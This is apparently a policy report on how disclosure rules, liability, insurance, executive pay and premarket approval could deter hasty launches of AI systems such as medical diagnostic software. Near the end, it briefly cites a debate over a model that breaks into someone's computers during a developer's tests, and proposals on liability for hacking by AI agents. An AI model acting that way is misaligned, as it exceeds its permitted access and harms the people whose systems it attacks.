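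The FDA's device summaries are available much earlier. A manufacturer that seeks 510(k) clearance usually prepares a summary of the evidence, which the FDA publishes after clearing the device. Hospitals and investors can then often see whether the manufacturer did a clinical study.

The summaries usually leave out the details needed to judge the study. Windecker and colleagues found that only 183 of the 505 AI devices with a reported clinical study had a published sensitivity, the share of patients with a disease whom the device correctly identifies. The summaries omitted the study's design for 259 devices, and gave data by sex for only 145 and by age for only 117. Most summaries therefore wouldn't show whether a device that works well on average misses most tumors in older women.

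In January 2025 draft guidance, the FDA suggested that manufacturers include a "model card", a short standard description of an AI model and its performance. A standard format would make devices easier to compare, but such guidance doesn't bind manufacturers.

Researchers could use the existing summaries to test whether investors reward validation, by comparing announcement returns for newly cleared devices with and without a clinical study. With 250 devices in each group and the three-day standard deviation of 3.5% used earlier, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 percentage points. It would work best for small companies, since a single device hardly affects the value of a large one.

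California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied to the most advanced AI models since January 1, 2026. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

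The law covers unlisted developers such as OpenAI, which is a big advantage over rules for listed companies. It also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But developers largely choose their own tests, and the law doesn't require them to disclose how long they tested a model or which planned tests they dropped. A developer can weaken its plan if it publishes the change with a justification. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, equal to about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

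New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Like California's law, it sets no minimum period of testing before launch.

A more useful release statement would give the dates when the developer finished the model and ended testing, and list any planned tests that remained unfinished. Dates alone can mislead, since automated tests are fast, but large changes in testing time would be worth explaining. The dates would also help researchers check whether Anthropic's testing times change now that it is listed.

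### Has compulsory disclosure made anything safer?

The best evidence comes from US mines. Since 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act has required mine owners that report to the SEC to include their safety records in their financial reports. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners don't report to the SEC. At the mines covered by the rule, citations for safety violations fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, while output per worker fell by about 0.9%.

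The safety records were already public on a government website, so the improvement came from showing them to investors. The small loss of productivity suggests that companies worked more carefully rather than just reporting fewer injuries. But government inspectors apply the same rules to every mine and publish the violations they find, whereas AI companies would disclose tests they designed themselves, so the effect could well be smaller.

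The evidence from restaurant hygiene grades is weaker. Los Angeles County made restaurants display them in 1998, and *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) traced the apparent improvement to an earlier salmonella outbreak and found no evidence that the grades had reduced illness.

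Disclosure can even do harm if companies can choose easy cases. New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgeons and hospitals in the early 1990s. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) found that providers responded partly by avoiding sicker patients, whose health suffered. An AI developer could likewise test a diagnostic system on clear images from healthy young adults. Companies therefore need to describe the patients when they publish results, which is the information most often missing from the FDA's summaries.

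### Boilerplate, secrets and hype

Companies may respond to a disclosure rule with sentences that could apply to anyone. In December 2024, SEC official Cicely LaMothe warned them against "boilerplate" statements about AI (Bloomberg Law's *SEC Warns Companies Against ‘Boilerplate’ Disclosures on AI* (2024)). According to freewritings.law, companies required to describe their boards' oversight of AI probably won't admit to having decided that they don't need any. This is a good objection to the advisory committee's request about boards, but it is weaker against a request for numbers, because "we tested the system on 412 patients in two hospitals" doesn't fit every company the way "we take safety seriously" does.

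Some investors look beyond the documents anyway. Wen and Guo found that long-term investors in China, such as social security funds, sold shares in companies that talked about AI more than they invested in it, and that visiting the companies helped them spot the gap. Analysts then lowered their ratings, and individual investors sold too. But these investors were checking whether the AI was real, and they can't easily tell from an office visit whether a medical system misses tumors.

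Publishing results costs little if a company has already done the tests. New tests could be expensive for a start-up, and a requirement to test on thousands of patients might leave the market to large manufacturers. Trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold results, because competitors can learn little about how a system works from its error rate and the number of patients tested. Companies have a better case for withholding details of a security flaw until they have fixed it.

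Disclosure could increase the reward for launching, which is its most worrying side effect. If companies had to list the AI systems they had put into use but not how they had tested them, investors would have another count of launches to compare. In Chen's small Chinese sample, announcements of completed adoption already had higher returns after 20 days than other announcements. The advisory committee's proposed report on consumer-facing AI could have this effect, but one more column in it could show how many patients or miles each system had been tested on before launch.

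## Which liability rules would make early launch unprofitable?

Liability makes an early launch unprofitable only if the company expects to pay for nearly all the harm, has the money to pay, and has managers who will still own shares when damages are due. No law in force in December 2026 ensures all three conditions. The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply from December 9, should help injured people win cases against companies that can pay. They do much less about small companies that would go bankrupt. Compulsory insurance or approval before sale is a better remedy for those companies.

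### Negligence, strict liability and defects

Under a negligence rule, an injured person has to prove that the company was careless. Under a well-known test that the US judge Learned Hand gave in 1947, a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. In the earlier example of a medical AI system, waiting nine months costs the company $10 million and prevents $24 million of expected harm, so launching early is careless. If earlier access is also worth $20 million to users, waiting costs $30 million in all, and launching early isn't careless.

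Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Product liability is usually a modified form of this, in which the injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. Many US courts call a design defective only if a reasonable safer design was available, so much of the dispute is again about whether the company took enough care.

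Negligence can deter an early launch more strongly than strict liability. A company that waited would pay nothing even if its system failed, while one that launched early might have to pay for any failure. With a 10% chance of $300 million in harm, launching early would add $30 million to the company's expected liability, compared with $24 million under strict liability. The manager in the example, who puts a weight of 0.4 on today's share price, would then wait if the company expected to pay for at least 78% of the harm, compared with 97% under strict liability. But the court has to find out which tests the company skipped, and the advantage over strict liability disappears if the company pays only for failures that those tests would have prevented.

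Securities law compensates investors who paid too much for their shares, so a patient who owns no shares can't sue under it.

### How large would damages have to be?

Suppose strict liability applies, but injured people win only half the time, counting those who never sue. With ordinary damages, the company then pays for 50% of the harm. The manager will wait only if damages are at least 0.97 ÷ 0.5, or about 1.94 times the harm, which is $583 million for a $300 million failure.

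| How often injured people win | Multiple needed if the weight on today's price is 0.4 | If the weight is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| Half the time | 1.94 | 1.02 |
| A quarter of the time | 3.89 | 2.04 |
| A tenth of the time | 9.72 | 5.09 |

Punitive damages, which US courts can add to compensation, could supply the extra amount. In the Key Largo case, the jury put the harm at about $129 million and Tesla's one-third share at $43 million, then added $200 million in punitive damages. The total against Tesla was about 1.9 times the whole harm, close to what the example requires when half of the victims win.

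That is a coincidence, though, because juries award punitive damages for outrageous conduct, not to make up for the victims who never sued. A company that was merely hasty might not face them. The US Supreme Court has also said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation will be constitutional. That limit would only just allow the 9.72 in the table, which includes the compensation itself.

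### Companies that can't pay

If the company in the example has only $150 million, it can pay for at most half of a $300 million failure, even if injured people always win. The manager launches early, and raising the damages doesn't change that decision. The economist Steven Shavell analyzed this "judgment-proof problem" in 1986. A company can't lose more than it owns, so it has too little reason to prevent harm beyond that amount.

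| Rule | Share of the harm the company bears | What the manager does |
|---|---|---|
| Injured people always win | 100% | Waits |
| They win half the time | 50% | Launches early |
| They win half the time and damages are doubled | 100% | Waits |
| They always win, but the company has $150 million | 50% | Launches early |
| They win half the time, damages are doubled, and the company has $150 million | 25% | Launches early |
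| Compulsory insurance, with a premium that depends on testing | 100% | Waits |
| Compulsory insurance, with the same premium for everyone | None | Launches early |

Compulsory insurance for the full $300 million would ensure victims get paid. Its effect on testing depends on what the insurer can see. An insurer that checks the test records would charge about $24 million more for an early launch, and the company would pay that whether or not the system failed. An unusually high premium would also alert investors that something was wrong.

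If the insurer can't check, insurance makes the incentive worse, as Shavell pointed out. The company in the example would risk nothing instead of its own $150 million. Making it pay the first $150 million of any claim would restore the old incentive and leave the insurer to pay victims the rest, but the manager would still launch early.

Insurers may decline to cover AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. An exclusion can give a rich company a stronger incentive to avoid harm, because it then pays claims from its own money. If the company is small, the main effect is that victims go unpaid. If no insurer sells the coverage, requiring companies to buy it before launch would effectively ban them from launching.

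US nuclear law offers a partial model for disasters that would cost more than any company or insurer could pay. Reactor operators must buy private insurance, and if an accident at one reactor costs more than that insurance covers, they must all contribute to a shared fund. This gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety, but the law caps what they owe.

### Deferred pay, clawback and directors' duties

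Changing when managers get paid can discourage early launch as much as changing what the company owes. If the manager can sell only 10% of his or her shares at the launch price instead of 40%, the share of the harm that the company must bear to make early launch unprofitable falls from 97% to 51%. If victims win half the time, damages need to be only 1.02 times the harm. The company with $150 million can bear at most 50% of the harm, slightly less than required, so its manager would have to be limited to selling less than 9% of his or her shares at the launch price.

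The shares also have to stay locked until faults appear. If managers can sell the rest when only half of the failures have surfaced, the required share returns to 102%. The Key Largo verdict took more than six years, and few pay plans last that long. Deferral doesn't remove the pressure on a company that needs a high share price because it is about to sell new shares.

Clawback, which means taking back pay after something goes wrong, is weaker if it recovers only the manager's gain. Suppose the manager owns 1% of the company and sells 40% of that stake at launch. The $20 million rise in market value then earns the manager $80,000. If the company takes that back whenever the system fails, the manager's expected loss is only $8,000, or 10% of the gain, and the required share falls from 97% to 92%.

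A clawback based on everything the manager received from the sale would be a much stronger deterrent. At a company worth $10 billion, the manager would have sold $40 million of shares. If the company bears 60% of the harm, losing 2% of those proceeds after a failure would be enough to make the manager wait.

Current US clawback rules don't make early launch unprofitable. Since late 2023, listed companies have had to recover certain executive bonuses after correcting their financial statements, even if no executive did anything wrong, but a misdiagnosis or crash doesn't normally lead to such a correction.

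Directors can be personally liable too, but only in extreme cases. Under a line of Delaware decisions that began with Caremark in 1996, shareholders can sue on the company's behalf if directors made no good-faith effort to monitor its central risks or knowingly ignored warnings. In 2019 Delaware's highest court let such a suit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak. The complaint alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety.

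A maker of medical AI whose board never asked about testing would be in a similar position. But Law360's *Operational AI Washing* notes that no final Delaware decision has yet applied Caremark to failures in governing AI. A board that receives regular safety reports and then approves a hasty launch would probably not be liable, because its approval would be bad judgment rather than bad faith. Any damages would go to the company, not to the people it injured. The duty is therefore more likely to make boards discuss testing than to delay a launch.

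### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective software without proof of carelessness. It covers products put on the market after December 8, 2026, while older products stay under the previous law. Under the recitals quoted in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, software counts as a product even when it runs in the cloud, but information does not. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's bad medical advice counts as defective software or as information.

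A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a product is meant to prevent damage, courts must consider any failure to prevent it, which could matter for a weapons scanner that misses a knife. People can claim for death, physical or psychological injury, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and loss of private data. Discrimination and purely financial losses are not covered.

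Several provisions should raise the share of the harm that companies pay:

- Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, which could include test records. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect, or that the defect caused the damage, once the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can rebut this.
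- A company's liability doesn't shrink because someone else also contributed to the injury. A bystander in a case like Key Largo could recover the full compensation from the carmaker, not just a third.
- Member states can no longer cap the total paid for injuries from the same defect. Germany's cap was €85 million, roughly a third of the harm in the example.

The directive penalizes companies more clearly for hiding bad test results than for not testing, since a company that never ran a test has no results to hand over. Courts also presume a product is defective if it broke mandatory safety rules. The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, so for now this presumption will depend on older laws, such as those on medical devices.

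A company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defense shouldn't protect a company that skipped a test, because the defense depends on whether the defect was discoverable, not on what the company knew.

The directive doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem. It allows but doesn't require member states to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, and it doesn't make companies buy insurance. It also doesn't provide for punitive damages.

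Claims also depend on national laws, because an injured person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Many countries were late to pass these laws. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three member states that had finished implementing the directive (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 that had published drafts, and 12 that had not. Germany passed its law on October 8, but Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by December 4, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

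National laws will still differ a little once they are all in place. Reed Smith reports that Finland won't allow the defense for undiscoverable defects, and that Finnish and Swedish proposals may make it easier for claimants to benefit from the presumptions. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that only the first court decisions will clarify when a software fault justifies damages.

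In 2025, the European Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive, a companion law it had proposed in 2022. The directive would have helped people who sue over carelessness, including by a hospital or other company using AI. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law, while a leading center-right member said the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

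*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a debate over who is responsible when AI agents cause harm during testing. The new directive covers only products on the market or in commercial use, so it may not apply to a model that breaks into someone's computers during a developer's own tests.

### Bills and overrides in the United States

Americans injured by AI mostly have to rely on state law, and courts haven't settled whether software counts as a product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court let a product liability claim over a chatbot go ahead.

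The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products (Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025)). People could sue developers in federal court over defective designs, missing warnings and broken promises. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, plaintiffs could win by showing that a reasonable alternative design existed or that the design was "manifestly unreasonable", a term the bill doesn't define.

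A hospital or other deployer could ask a court to drop it from a suit if the developer is available and solvent (Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*). This might reduce the problem of developers that can't pay damages, because hospitals would have a reason to avoid them or require them to carry insurance.

Recent proposals focus on AI agents and disasters. In October 2026, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy proposed civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, has published a model bill that would make developers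 of the most advanced models pay for catastrophic harm even if the product was not shown to be defective. That would remove the need to prove a defect, but a large enough catastrophe would still bankrupt the developer.

Other bills could weaken liability by overriding state law. A June 2026 House draft would block certain state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). A Senate draft in September combined an override of state law with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The Senate talks had stalled by the end of that month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). None of these proposals had become law by early December.

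The wording of an override matters more than its length. If it blocks only laws written specifically for AI, injured people can still sue under a state's ordinary negligence and product law. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), a March draft might leave substantial room for general state laws. If an override also blocked ordinary claims without replacing them, the company in the example would bear none of the harm, and even a manager who cared only about long-run value would launch early.

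The same danger arises if Congress offers immunity to companies that accept outside audits and publish more about their systems, one of the approaches described in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025). Companies might become more open about their mistakes, but fear of damages would no longer hold them back, so the audit would have to be strict enough to stop a launch.

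### Approval before sale

If a company can't sell a system until a regulator has seen the test results, it can't profit from skipping the tests, however its managers are paid and however little money it has. Shavell argued in 1984 that regulation works better than liability when companies can't pay for the harm they cause or are likely to avoid being sued, and that liability works better when companies know much more about the risks than the regulator does. Requiring approval makes sense for a start-up's cancer detector, since the company may have little money and patients may never learn that the software missed a tumor. It makes less sense for software that changes every week and can do only minor damage.

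A regulator that approves devices may ask for too many tests, because people blame it for approving a dangerous device but seldom for delaying a good one. It also has to examine both careful and hasty companies, while courts deal only with cases where someone claims to have been harmed.

For medical devices, Lee and colleagues suggest either requiring prospective tests, which follow new patients instead of reusing old records, or granting clearances that lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. A temporary clearance would let patients benefit early, and the company could postpone the tests but not avoid them. But the company would still earn money from the early launch, and the first patients would bear the risk. Limiting sales to a few supervised hospitals until the data arrive would reduce that risk.

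The lapse has to be automatic. Lee and colleagues found that 108 of the 182 recall events they studied were still unresolved when the study ended, including 20 that had been open for more than three years. If each withdrawal required a new decision, companies could probably keep selling for years, especially once hospitals depended on the device.

Stricter approval can also limit patients' right to sue manufacturers. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most product liability claims under state law over devices with premarket approval. Manufacturers generally don't have this protection for devices with 510(k) clearance, which include nearly all AI devices. If Congress required premarket approval for AI devices without changing that rule, patients would get better-tested devices but lose most of their claims against manufacturers.

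### Proving the cause

Critics of liability object that injured people often can't prove AI caused their injury. If AI software missed a patient's tumor, the patient would have to show that a reliable system would have caught it and that earlier treatment would have helped.

Statistics can help victims prove that an early launch caused a failure if the skipped tests would have greatly reduced the risk. In the example, an early launch raises the chance of a failure from 2% to 10%, so if the system fails, there is an 80% chance that the early launch caused it. That is enough for a court that requires only that causation be more likely than not. If the risk had risen from 2% to 3.5%, the chance would be 43%, and every victim could lose even though the early launch caused nearly half of the failures. Liability therefore deters large increases in risk much better than small ones.

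European courts had begun to ease the burden of proof before the new directive. Chambers' *Defective by Design* describes a 2015 case on pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. The EU's Court of Justice held that a device could count as defective because it belonged to a group with an unusually high failure rate, without proof that the patient's own device was faulty. This reasoning suits software well, since every hospital using the same version has the same fault.

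### Lost innovation and delayed benefits

Liability could also discourage useful products, though the evidence is mixed. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that US laws limiting doctors' and hospitals' liability were followed by fewer medical device patents, presumably because demand for safer devices fell. In a later study, they found that innovation in medical implants dropped sharply after lawsuits frightened suppliers of the plastics used in them. The suppliers earned little from implants but faced large claims.

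Companies that supply general-purpose AI models could react as the plastics suppliers did. If a supplier earns a few thousand dollars a year from a start-up that makes diagnostic software, but could owe $300 million if the software fails, the supplier may ban medical uses. Under the new EU rules, an injured person can recover full damages from any one of the liable companies. The start-up could reassure its supplier by carrying enough insurance, if it can find an insurer.

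A more serious objection is that strict liability can prevent early launches that would do more good than harm, as in the version of the example where earlier access was worth $20 million to users. A negligence rule handles that case better in principle, because a court could count the users' gain as a reason to launch, though the company would need evidence of it.
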